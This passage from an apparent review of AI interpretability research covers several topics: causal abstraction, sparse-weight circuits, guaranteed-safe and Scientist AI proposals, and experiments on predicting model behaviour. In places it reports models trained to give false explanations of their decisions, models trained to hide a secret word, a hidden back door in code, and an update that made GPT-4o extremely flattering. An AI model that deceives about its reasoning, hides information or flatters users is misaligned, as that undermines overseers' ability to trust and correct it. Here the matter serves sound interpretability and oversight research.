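A mathematical result by Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, came up in a later online discussion in support of this view. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg showed that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to a certain complexity must be about that complex itself. The core of the proof is short:

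1. Take any program that predicts the next digit, 0 or 1, from the digits so far.
2. Build a sequence by running the program at each step and writing down the opposite of its prediction. The program gets every digit wrong.
3. The instructions for building this sequence are only a few lines longer than the program itself. So for every predictor there is a sequence, barely more complex than the predictor, that it can never learn.

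Ordinary text is not a sequence designed to defeat its reader, so the theorem doesn't show how complex a language model has to be. The theorem also concerns length, and a long text can still be readable. Encrypting an encyclopedia preserves its facts but makes it useless to a reader. 1a3orn's argument makes it very likely that a model of everything has to be big, but it gives weaker support to the claim that the model's form makes no difference.

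Byrnes, who had made a similar point about parameter counts in reply to Wentworth, asked in 2025 what exactly the complaint about matrices was. If the 175 billion parameters of the language model GPT-3 were arrows in a causal graph without labels, a researcher could read that node 484280985 is connected to node 687664334 with weight 0.034, and Byrnes doesn't see how that would help. Making the model tiny wouldn't be realistic either. An adult knows about 20,000 words, so a model with 175,000 parameters would have fewer than nine for each word and everything the person knows about it.

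Byrnes also separates the learning algorithm from what it learns. People can write a short, readable learning algorithm, as they did for GPT-3, but GPT-3's weights are still unreadable. One commenter replied that before deep learning succeeded, researchers could reasonably have hoped for a learning algorithm that stored its concepts in a known format and used them in known ways, so that people could look up any concept even if there were a billion. MYCIN's rules had a known format, which made each rule easy to find and read but did not show why a rule was there or which parts of its order mattered.

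### Restricting how a system is built

Connor Leahy, who founded the AI company Conjecture, defends the search for alternatives with a principle from computer security. To make a complex system secure, engineers restrict how they build it instead of trying to secure it afterwards. Proving something about a program written in a suitable style can be easy, while proving even simple things about a program from an unknown source can be practically impossible.

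Leahy's example is the Collatz conjecture, which is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Starting from 6, the sequence is 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Nobody had proved the conjecture at the time, despite enormous effort. Leahy advises using construction methods that never produce such problems. Critics pointed out that mathematicians had proved a good deal about Collatz sequences, and that computers had checked every starting number up to 2⁷¹, more than an ordinary 64-bit number can hold. The example was therefore unlucky, but the principle doesn't depend on it.

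Byrnes accepts the principle and gives a clearer example. A programmer can easily write a program that is certain to stop, but nobody can guess whether some programs of unknown origin will stop. A decision tree always stops because no path returns to an earlier question, and a reader can tell this without reading the questions.

However, a restriction guarantees only the properties that follow from it. XCON's designers restricted it to if-then rules, which made each rule readable but did not stop rules from interfering with each other. To prevent that, they would have needed a different restriction, such as modules that can't change each other's data. Large conventional programs rely on such restrictions, which help explain how people can maintain the game engines and epidemic simulators that Tan mentioned, although nobody knows any of them completely. Even so, Byrnes notes that access to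 someone else's source code doesn't reliably reveal a deliberate back door, especially in a large program.

Cole Wyeth's essay *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025) argues that the pressure to perform well pushes learning systems towards opacity, even when they are designed to be transparent. This can also happen when people write the rules, as in MYCIN, where one rule goes straight from a low white blood cell count to three kinds of bacteria. A full explanation would include weakened immunity and the bacteria that normally live in the body, but the people who wrote the rule left these steps out because the program gave the right advice without them. Rewarding a learning algorithm for speed and accuracy favours shortcuts for the same reason, and the algorithm, unlike a person writing rules, won't have to explain them to a colleague later.

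Some participants in the discussion of Byrnes's essay would accept an unreadable model of the world if they could read and replace the goals of the AI that uses it. Others replied that the goals depend on concepts in that model. A goal about "humans" or "kindness" uses the model's version of the concept, which may differ slightly from ours. The grounding problem therefore affects the goals too, even if people can read them.

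### Guaranteed safe AI

Two proposals would have people check an explicit world model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, describes a system with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't. The AI can be an ordinary neural network that nobody can read.

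Suppose a neural network controls the inlet of a water tank and reads the water level once a minute. The world model has two statements: the level rises by at most 2 cm a minute when the inlet is open, and it doesn't rise when the inlet is closed. The specification is that the level must never exceed 100 cm. If the level starts below 99 cm and the inlet always closes when the reading is above 97 cm, the level can't pass 99 cm. So the verifier only has to prove that the network closes the inlet at every reading above 97 cm. People would read the two statements and the specification, and a simple program could check the proof.

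The world model leaves out rain, so if rain falls into the tank, the tank may overflow even though the proof contains no mistake. Somebody has to notice the omission, just as somebody had to know what tetracycline does to teeth. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models partly by how well people can check for such gaps. They rank an opaque simulator trained on data low, learned causal models that people can test against the scientific literature higher, and causal models that human experts have fully audited higher still.

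Auditing a world model is realistic for a tank, and perhaps for a power grid. An AI that gives advice on any subject would need a world model covering about as much as Cyc was meant to. The proposal relies on AI to help write the model, which could remove the 2,000 person-years of typing, but experts would still have to read the result. In 2024 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency began funding this approach through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme led by Dalrymple that planned to start with limited areas such as electricity grids.

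### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks and one of Dalrymple's co-authors, proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it (*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). It would have a world model that generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. One use would be to block dangerous actions by other AI systems.

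Because several theories can fit the same data, the system would average their predictions, weighted by each theory's probability. Suppose it gives one theory a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and a proposed action has a 1% chance of causing serious harm under the first and a 60% chance under the second. The overall chance of harm is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.069, or about 7%. If the limit is 5%, the system blocks the action, even though the chance of harm is only 1% under the more likely theory. A person reviewing the decision could read both theories and see that most of the risk came from the less likely one.

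People would therefore read theories and the claims in them rather than weights. But Bengio and colleagues expect large neural networks to propose the theories and calculate the probabilities, since exact calculation over all possible theories is infeasible. As with topic models, the system's answer can differ from the one the readable part implies. A reviewer who agrees with every theory shown would still have to trust or test the network that produced the 7%.

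Both proposals had become funded research programmes by 2026. Bengio started a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI, with about $30 million from donors. The two founding papers describe designs and research plans, but neither presents a readable world model that covers nearly as much as a language model.

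## Neural networks trained to have readable circuits

Each step of a neural network's computation can be traced, but a large network takes too many steps for anyone to follow. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstraction* (2023) that researchers know all the low-level causal facts about a network, because they have its weights and functions. They still can't tell from these facts what general principles its behaviour follows.

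Mechanistic interpretability researchers look for a shorter description of a trained network, often a small causal graph with named variables. Causal models then serve as explanations of neural networks instead of alternatives to them.

### Units that respond to unrelated things

Naming each unit after what it responds to, the obvious first step, often fails because a single unit responds to several unrelated things. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a 2021 study of the language model BERT, in which researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that activated one unit most strongly. When they switched to a different collection of text, the unit responded most to other kinds of sentence.

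A common explanation is superposition, which means that a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own combination of values. Two units can represent three concepts like this:

| Concept in the text | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1 | 0 |
| Music | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Tax | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The two values together identify the concept, but neither unit has a meaning of its own. The arrangement works well if the concepts rarely occur together. In a text about both music and tax, the values add up to −1 and 0, the exact opposite of the values for rain.

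In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tried to untangle such mixtures in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model. They trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the values of the model's units as a sum of a few "features" from a list of up to 34 million. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for any token (a word or part of a word). One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in text and in pictures, although the autoencoder had learned only from text. This is good evidence of grounding for that feature. But the team said it had no rigorous way to check whether the features capture the model's calculations.

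Single units may be more useful than this work suggests. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that a description of a language model in terms of its neurons can be as sparse as one in terms of autoencoder features. But a description with few parts can still be hard to read if the parts have no clear meaning.

### Testing a causal graph against a network

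Causal abstraction is a theory of when a small causal graph is a faithful simplification of a network. Each variable in the graph stands for a group of units, much as an inflation rate stands for millions of prices. The usual test is to swap values between inputs:

1. Run the network on one input and record the values of the units that supposedly represent a variable.
2. Run it on a second input, but replace the values of those units with the recorded ones.
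3. Make the same swap in the causal graph and compare the two outputs.

The earlier network that detects whether a patient has exactly one of two warning signs shows why this is necessary. Unit P is the number of signs, unit Q is 1 only if both are present, and the output is P − 2Q. Somebody might instead think that P detects the first sign, Q detects the second, and the output is 1 if exactly one of them detects something. This account predicts the right output for all four kinds of patient. But suppose we run the network on a patient with only the first sign and replace the value of P with its value for a patient with only the second. If the account were right, neither unit would now detect anything and the output would be 0. The output is still 1, because P is 1 for both patients. Of the 16 ways to choose the two patients, this account predicts the network's output after the swap for only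 six, while the correct account predicts it for all 16.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps with matching outputs. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), a score of 100% means the graph is an exact simplification of the network, and a lower score measures how closely the graph approximates it.

This answers part of Wentworth's complaint about names. Someone who labels a group of units can check whether they play the role the label describes. However, the test covers only the network, so if a clinic records the first sign wrongly, every swap can still come out as predicted.

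### Setting most of the weights to zero

Small graphs are hard to find in ordinary networks because each unit is connected to thousands of others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) therefore trained networks with few connections. These were small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, and they learned to predict Python code. After each training step, the researchers set all but the largest weights in each table of weights to zero. They let every weight be nonzero at first, then gradually lowered the number allowed until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

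They also wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two possible next tokens. In one, it has to close a string (a piece of quoted text) with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. To find the circuit for a task, they used an algorithm that looked for the smallest set of nodes that could do the task with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token. A node is the smallest part of the network they considered, such as a single neuron. Nodes outside the set were switched off by fixing each one at its average value over the training text, so that they carried no information about the input.

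The team found that each circuit still did its task when they switched off everything else, and that the rest of the network did the task badly when they switched off only the circuit. Circuits in a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well.

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times more compute to train and run than dense models of the same ability. Making a model of a given size sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model bigger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They consider it infeasible to train the most capable models this way.

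In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) avoid this expense by starting with an existing network. They replace a table of weights with the product of two sparse tables, which creates new units with few connections. They rank these units on one set of examples, then test the top-ranked ones on held-out examples by removing either those units or all the others. Their circuits typically needed fewer connections than those of rival methods to reach the same scores, and the method worked on a model with 27 billion parameters. But the product only approximates the original table, and in most tests they replaced just one table in the network.

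### How one circuit closes a string

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine connections. It works like this:

1. In the first layer, two neurons respond to the opening quotation mark. One detects quotation marks and is positive for both kinds. The other classifies them and is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the current position. It gives most weight to tokens where the detector is high, so it copies almost entirely from the opening mark.
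3. The head copies the classifier's value. If the opening mark gets 95% of the weight and its value there is −1, the result is about −0.95.
4. A negative result makes a single closing mark more likely, and a positive result makes a double one more likely.

A person can run this circuit by hand, so it is simulatable as well as traceable. The whole network isn't simulatable, because it does many other things. The tests with the switches show that these nodes are enough for the task and that the network needs them, but not what any node means. To find out what the nodes mean, the researchers looked at when they were active across the training text. Some nodes had a single meaning everywhere, while others did not.

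The researchers also tested their interpretation of the classifier by changing its value. They trained a sparse model together with translators that convert its internal values into those of an existing dense model. When they changed the classifier from "double" to "single" in the sparse model and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect.

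### Predicting the network's mistakes

A second circuit let the researchers predict the network's behaviour on new kinds of input. In Python, a simple list ends with one square bracket, and a list inside another list ends with two. The circuit marks each opening bracket, averages the marks over all tokens so far, and chooses two closing brackets if the average is high enough.

Suppose an opening bracket counts as 1, any other token counts as 0, and the threshold is 0.15. A simple list with one opening bracket among ten tokens has an average of 0.1, and a nested list with two has 0.2, so the circuit classifies both correctly. But a nested list with 40 tokens has an average of 0.05, so the circuit treats it as a simple list. An unmatched bracket in a comment before a simple list raises the average to 0.2, so the circuit treats the list as nested.

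Both tricks worked when Gao and colleagues tried them. The full network, and not only the circuit, got long nested lists wrong, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is predictive understanding, because researchers who knew that the network takes an average could work out where it would fail, on inputs unlike the ones they had used to find the circuit. But the evidence comes from one circuit. The team explained only three circuits in detail, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day's work. The explanation of the third, which tracks whether a variable holds text or a set, is partial.

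Other circuits have given wrong predictions about the full model. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained small transformers on simple stories and found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. One task was to predict the final pronoun in sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The sentences used for pruning always had one male and one female name, so two rules fit them equally well: match the first name, or choose the opposite of the second. Sentences with two names of the same gender distinguish between the rules. On these, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, so it must have matched the first name. Drori ran the pruning 100 times and kept the 77 circuits that did the original task well. Many gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on the same-gender sentences, because they followed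 the other rule.

Pruning even found a circuit for a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. This circuit had about 30 nodes, compared with about ten for the normal pronouns. Some nodes had a different meaning in the pruned circuit than in the full network, including one that distinguished questions from statements only after pruning.

A commenter on Drori's post suggests that this can happen because an algorithm that can switch off thousands of nodes can choose a set whose removal has effects that cancel out, so the remaining circuit gives the right answer for the wrong reason. The commenter proposes testing the circuit with a second algorithm that switches some of the discarded nodes back on in whatever combination does the most harm. A faithful circuit should still give the right answer under this test.

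Drori's results show that a readable circuit can do its task and still mislead people about the network. They don't show that the string and bracket circuits are wrong. Drori switched nodes off by setting them to zero instead of to their average, which gave smaller but perhaps less faithful circuits, and concludes that the pruning method is flawed, but not that sparse training is. Circuits found by other methods can mislead people too. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests another tool for finding circuits on a small model whose workings are known. The tool can turn a calculation with several steps into a sum of one-step calculations that gives the same outputs.

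### Explaining one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) study when a single weight matters across all the text a model was built for, rather than choosing a task and pruning the model. They set the weight to zero, find the tokens where the model's predictions change most, have a language model write 100 short rules that might describe those places, and keep the best rule.

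The rule must pass three tests to count as an explanation. Suppose removing the weight raises the model's total error on a text by 100 points.

- **Recovery:** Restoring the weight only where the rule applies must remove at least 75 of those points.
- **Inverse:** Restoring it only where the rule does not apply must remove at most 25.
- **Coverage:** The rule may apply to at most half of the text, which excludes rules such as "always".

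One weight in Gao's model matters at the words "import" and "from", and this rule scored 100% on recovery and 0% on the inverse test. The researchers also retested every rule on text that wasn't used to write it. The strictest figures count only weights whose rules reliably passed across ten such samples.

| Share of nonzero weights with a rule that passes | Same text | One held-out sample | Ten held-out samples |
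|---|---|---|---|
| Gao's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The gap between sparse and dense models widened as the test got stricter, so most of the apparent explanations in dense models fit the sample only by chance. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with a large effect had reliable rules. Using a different language model to write the rules changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points, but the ranking of the four models stayed the same.

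Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that people can explain the great majority of a sparse model's parameters, but they reach this majority by including the parameters that are zero. Zeros make the network simpler because a reader can ignore them, but they don't help anyone understand the 85% of nonzero weights in Gao's model that have no reliable rule.

The rules that passed are evidence of a limited kind of grounding, because they link a weight to recognisable features of the text. They also predict where removing the weight would matter in unseen text, but not what the model will output there or what the weight contributes to the calculation. The held-out samples came from the same kind of text, so they don't test what happens on unfamiliar inputs like Gao's very long lists. Some of the unexplained weights may have meanings that a short rule about neighbouring words can't express.

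### A language model with a readable layer

Making only one layer of a network readable takes fewer resources than making the whole network readable. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) did this in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* with Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model from Guide Labs. They built an automated system that labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with over 33,000 concepts, from broad ones like sport to narrow ones like ranked-choice ballot counting. The model learned to detect these concepts while it learned to predict text. Its score for each possible next token is the sum of contributions from the concepts, plus a remainder that no named concept accounts for.

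Suppose the token "goal" gets 2.0 points from the concept "football", 0.5 from "ambition" and 0.3 from the remainder, for a total of 2.8. Anyone can work out that removing "football" will lower the score to 0.8, without running the model again. Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable if its explanations meet five conditions:

1. The concepts are part of the calculation that produces the output.
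2. The stated contributions predict the effect of a change before anyone makes it.
3. The model's training covered changes of that kind.
4. The description of each concept is accurate.
5. The concepts account for at least a fixed share of the output, and the model reports the rest.

They call this a targeted guarantee and do not claim that people can understand the whole model. The sum guarantees the first two conditions for concepts. The third condition matters most for input words. Deleting a word can cause errors in an ordinary model that was not trained on text with gaps, so the team trained Steerling-8B on text with missing words.

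Arithmetic can't guarantee the fourth condition, which is about grounding. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. Its contribution would still be exactly right, but its label would be incomplete. Training on labelled text makes such hidden information less likely, and the team also tested whether people recognise the concepts.

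Predictive understanding is also limited. The sum predicts how a score will change after an edit to an input the model has already processed, but a person can't know which concepts the model will detect in a new text without running the opaque layers that detect them.

The readable part of Steerling-8B has about 320 million parameters, or 4% of the total. In experiments with smaller models, adding this part made the model slightly worse at predicting text, but the penalty did not grow with more computing power. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score was within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Larger models also did better on the team's measures of interpretability, for example by relying more on concepts and less on the remainder. This approach reduces efficiency much less than weight sparsity does, but it also explains much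 less of the model's computation, since Gao's circuits describe every step from input to output.

### Whether a large model has a short description

AI Frontiers argues that researchers want descriptions of huge models to be both detailed and short enough for a person to grasp, and that these goals are incompatible. The weights of the most advanced models fill terabytes. If a paragraph could capture their behaviour, a far smaller model could presumably do the same job. Shortening a description also removes the unusual cases, where the risks often are. In a 2023 study of the language model Chinchilla, researchers spent months finding the units involved in one task, but those units did worse when the format of the questions changed slightly.

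This is a strong argument against a short description of a whole language model, and it fits 1a3orn's view that the difficulty comes from the subject matter. It is weaker against short descriptions of single behaviours. The evidence on unusual cases is mixed. The bracket circuit revealed mistakes nobody had been looking for, but many of Drori's pronoun circuits got the unusual sentences wrong. Gao and colleagues concede that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

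Christopher Potts, a co-author of *Causal Abstraction*, is more optimistic. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) notes that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists have not given up on understanding those. But he also admits he has no success story in AI safety to cite. When an update made GPT-4o extremely flattering, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it without finding a circuit.

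In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao defends the field by pointing to its progress. In 2022, the best-known circuit in a language model had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. The sparse models do tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao's next goal is a fully interpretable model as capable as GPT-1, a 2018 language model. Such a model could help researchers recognise similar circuits in larger networks. Gao admits that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests, and that neurons picked at random from the sparse models are much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits.

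One commenter replied that full understanding is unattainable because a capable model contains more detail than a person can hold in mind. Looking up only the details relevant to one question doesn't solve this, since the person would also have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network overturns the answer. The commenter had once hoped that good but imperfect arguments would be enough, but became less optimistic because when researchers switch off one part of a network, other parts sometimes take over its work. A part can therefore matter a great deal even if removing it changes almost nothing.

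## Predicting language models that follow a hidden decision tree

A fair comparison of decision trees and neural networks requires the same rule in both forms. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) trained 720 small language models to follow randomly generated decision trees, so that each rule existed as both a tree and a network. It then tested how well a predictor could anticipate each model's decisions without seeing the tree, and whether tools for looking inside the model helped.

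### Random rules for buying a car

In one of three scenarios, the model reads a description of a car and recommends for or against buying it. A typical input describes a black 2020 BMW with 300 horsepower, all-wheel drive, 30 miles per gallon, five seats and a leather interior, in new condition, for $50,000. Every description covers the same ten named fields. Five, such as brand and condition, have two possible values, and the other five, such as price and horsepower, are numbers.

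The researchers generated a tree for each model, with one to four questions on every path. A tree of depth four has 15 questions and 16 leaves. A tree of depth two might recommend used cars under $50,000 and new cars over $55,000. The rules are random, so knowing about cars doesn't help anyone guess them.

Zhong and colleagues trained copies of Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model with about two billion parameters, each on 100,000 examples in about 1,000 wordings. They kept a copy only if it agreed with its tree on more than 95% of 2,000 held-out cases, in a wording not used in training. About one in ten copies failed, and the researchers trained new ones to replace them.

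A third of the models also learned to add a correct reason to each answer, such as "yes, because condition = used and price < 50,000". Another third learned to give a false reason, taken from a second tree that used none of the same fields. The rest learned only to answer yes or no.

The predictor consisted of two larger language models. GPT-5.1 received ten random cars with the model's answers and wrote a rule that seemed to fit the answers, and GPT-4.1 applied this rule to 90 other cars. In some conditions, GPT-5.1 also received the text the model wrote when "because" was added after its answer, or the output of one interpretability tool for the same ten cars.

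The researchers varied the explanations because a tool can look useful even when asking the model would have worked as well. They also proved a limit on how much a tool can help. Let I be the information, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), that the tool's output adds about the model's decision beyond the examples, the explanation and the new input. The tool can then raise an ideal predictor's accuracy by at most √(I/2). If I is 0.02, for example, accuracy can rise by at most ten percentage points. If I is zero, the tool can't help an ideal predictor, but it could still help an imperfect one by repeating something that predictor had overlooked.

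### Ten examples, with and without a tool

The main comparison included six tools:

- **Gradient** scores each word by how much a tiny change in its internal representation would shift the model's preference between yes and no.
- **RelP**, short for relevance patching, uses a modified version of the same calculation to divide responsibility for the answer among the words.
- **Logit lens** converts the unfinished calculation at each layer into the words the model would favour if it stopped there.
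- **Nearest words** lists the words whose representations are most similar to the model's internal values at each layer.
- **Sparse autoencoder** lists the features that most affected the answer, with a short automatic description of each.
- **Circuit tracing** produces a graph of such features, with arrows showing how they promote or suppress each other between the input and the answer.

The table shows the percentage of held-out decisions that the predictor got right. The depth columns are for models trained without explanations, and the last three columns are averages over all depths. The averages have a margin of error of about two points, at 90% confidence.

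| Predictor sees ten examples and | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | No explanations | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing else | 94.4 | 83.9 | 64.5 | 57.2 | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| the model's own explanation | 97.0 | 87.1 | 64.2 | 57.3 | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP | 96.6 | 90.4 | 70.9 | 60.8 | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| gradient | 96.6 | 87.7 | 68.5 | 58.6 | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
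| logit lens | 94.6 | 82.8 | 64.6 | 56.6 | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| nearest words | 94.9 | 81.1 | 63.7 | 58.6 | 74.6 | 73.5 | 75.1 |
| sparse autoencoder | 94.1 | 81.3 | 65.9 | 58.0 | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| circuit tracing | 92.3 | 79.2 | 65.0 | 57.2 | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Reading the models' explanations helped more than any tool when the explanations were true, but made the predictor slightly worse than it was with the examples alone when they were false. RelP and the gradient method improved predictions in all three groups, while the other four tools gave no reliable benefit.

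Even with true explanations, the predictor was wrong about 18% of the time. Each explanation covered only one path through the tree, and the researchers cut it off after ten tokens. If all 16 endings of a depth-four tree are equally likely, ten random cars reach fewer than eight of them on average.

At depth four, every method in the table was right about 57% to 61% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Copying the model's answer for the most similar of the ten cars scored 59.0%, better than every tool except RelP.

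Another simple method was to generate 200,000 random trees, keep those that agreed with the ten answers, and have them vote on each new car. It was right 77.1% of the time for models without explanations and 78.5% for models with false explanations, where it nearly matched RelP. Knowing that the hidden rule was a small tree therefore helped nearly as much as the best tool for looking inside the network, although someone investigating a real model wouldn't know the rule's form.

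RelP helped the predictor more with identifying which fields mattered than with predicting decisions. At depth four, 81% of the fields the predictor named with RelP were in the tree, compared with 50% when it had only the examples. But the predictor still found less than half of the tree's fields, and it can't tell from a field alone what the threshold is or which answers lead to a yes.

### Which fields are present and which ones matter

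Most of the tools failed because their output depended mainly on which fields the description contained. Every description contains the same ten fields, whether or not the model uses them. The table shows the average scores that two tools gave to four fields in 80 car models, separated by whether the field was in the model's tree.

| Field | RelP, not in tree | RelP, in tree | Logit lens, not in tree | Logit lens, in tree |
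|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand | 3.0 | 10.2 | −9.9 | −9.5 |
| Horsepower | 6.9 | 15.7 | −5.3 | −5.2 |
| Condition | 2.5 | 9.0 | −4.0 | −3.3 |
| Price | 7.3 | 15.7 | −1.7 | −0.9 |

With RelP, each of these four fields scores at least twice as high when the model uses it. With the logit lens, price scores higher than brand even if the tree includes brand but not price. Across the five fields with two possible values, which field was being scored explained 47% of the variation in logit lens scores, and whether the tree included that field explained only another 2%. For RelP, the figures were 3% and 56%.

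The autoencoder features have the same problem. One model recommended every used car and rejected every new one. For a used BMW, one version of the tool reported strong features for "references to the BMW brand and its products" and "features related to automobile safety", along with weaker ones about condition. All these descriptions fit the text, but a predictor can't learn from them that only condition affects the answer. In tests of whether scores can identify the fields in the tree, the autoencoder tools had an AUC of about 0.50, which is chance, while RelP and the gradient method exceeded 0.79 for every field.

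One possible reason is that the autoencoders came from the original Gemma model and might not suit the retrained copies. Zhong and colleagues tried mixing general text into the training to keep the copies closer to the original, but the tools did no better. They also had an AI coding agent spend about 25 hours trying 78 ways of combining and presenting the information. The agent found no new source of information, and its best version scored 82.7% on the car models, compared with 80.7% for RelP.

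### A reader who has the tree

Someone who had the tree and followed it correctly could predict the network almost perfectly, because the researchers kept only models that agreed with their trees on more than 95% of validation cases. For a tree of depth four, this means answering four questions per car. Without the tree, prediction accuracy was 60.8% with the best tool and ten examples.

Part of this gap arises because the reader starts with the complete rule, while the predictor has to infer it from ten cases. But the network's weights are also a complete description of its behaviour, and nobody can predict its decisions by reading two billion numbers. For these rules, the tree is clearly the more useful description. It lets a person predict the network's decisions without running the network, although they have to work through the tree instead and can make mistakes, as Slack's participants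 did.

The rules also favour trees, because the researchers chose only rules that a small tree can express. Other rules, such as parity or a weighted sum of all ten fields, can need enormous trees. For an ordinary language model, nobody knows whether a small tree can express a given behaviour. Zhong and colleagues claim only that their networks behave as the trees do, not that the networks contain trees.

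The experiment covers small models, shallow trees and inputs with clearly named fields. The predictors couldn't choose which cars to ask about, although a well-chosen question can reveal much more than a random one. They were also language models, so people might use the tools better or worse. The researchers argue that tools that fail in such a simple setting are unlikely to succeed in harder ones. Their argument is reasonable for recovering a rule from little data, but a tool could still be useful for something else, such as detecting that a model is internally representing a topic its answer doesn't mention.

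### Predicting behaviour that nobody planted

Training a model to follow an artificial rule may leave traces that ordinary behaviour does not. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, therefore tested tools on surprising behaviour they found in existing models. For example, Gemma-3-27B misread a piece of code that produces a random whole number. Given the values 10 and 2 for the parameters "max" and "min", the code returns numbers from 2 to 11, but the model said 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 attempts. The parameter names had misled it, since it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

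An AI agent found thousands of such cases, mostly in responses to real users' prompts, and edited the prompts to see which changes affected the behaviour. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, then judged whether a particular edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. The scored questions covered only edits that had changed the frequency by at least 50 points or by no more than 15, so that chance variation would rarely affect the right answer.

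On 1,294 questions about Gemma-3-27B, the predictor reached an AUC of 0.814 from the conversation alone. It did no better with any of three tools that read the model's internal values, scoring between 0.808 and 0.812. One tool was a sparse autoencoder, and the other two were language models trained to describe internal values or answer questions about them. The tools didn't help GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro either, and one reduced Gemini's score from 0.793 to 0.654.

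The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. For the tool that describes internal values in words, Karvonen and colleagues checked 479 cases where the edit changed the behaviour, and the output stated the causal link in only three. In one misleading case, Gemma looked up the channel of a Twitch streamer called xqc, whom the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions of its internal values mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

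Such tools have helped in earlier tests with planted behaviour. A model trained to hide a secret word may have that word active internally even when the prompt doesn't contain it, which makes the word easy to notice. The cause of natural behaviour is usually in the prompt, and it is hard to work out which part matters. None of the three tools was a gradient method, so these results don't contradict the benefit that Zhong and colleagues found for RelP. The researchers also excluded tools that change the model's internal values, because using them would come close to running the experiment that the predictor was supposed to predict.

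The score of 0.814 is evidence that some predictive understanding is possible without following any of the network's steps. The score may overstate how predictable language models are, because the researchers filtered out behaviour without a clear cause, such as a story's heroine changing from Sarah to Anna after a trivial edit. But the tools gave no advantage even on the unfiltered questions.

A model's own explanations can help more. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), such explanations made other models' predictions of its behavior more accurate by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. The models that gave the explanations had not learned to give false reasons, so the result resembles the one for the group with true explanations in *Pando*, although nobody had trained these models to explain a known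 rule.

Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict the effects of edits on their own behaviour. The trained models did about as well as Opus 4.8, but there was no sign that they had special access to their own workings, since a different model trained on the same data predicted their behaviour equally well.

### Judging interpretations by their predictions

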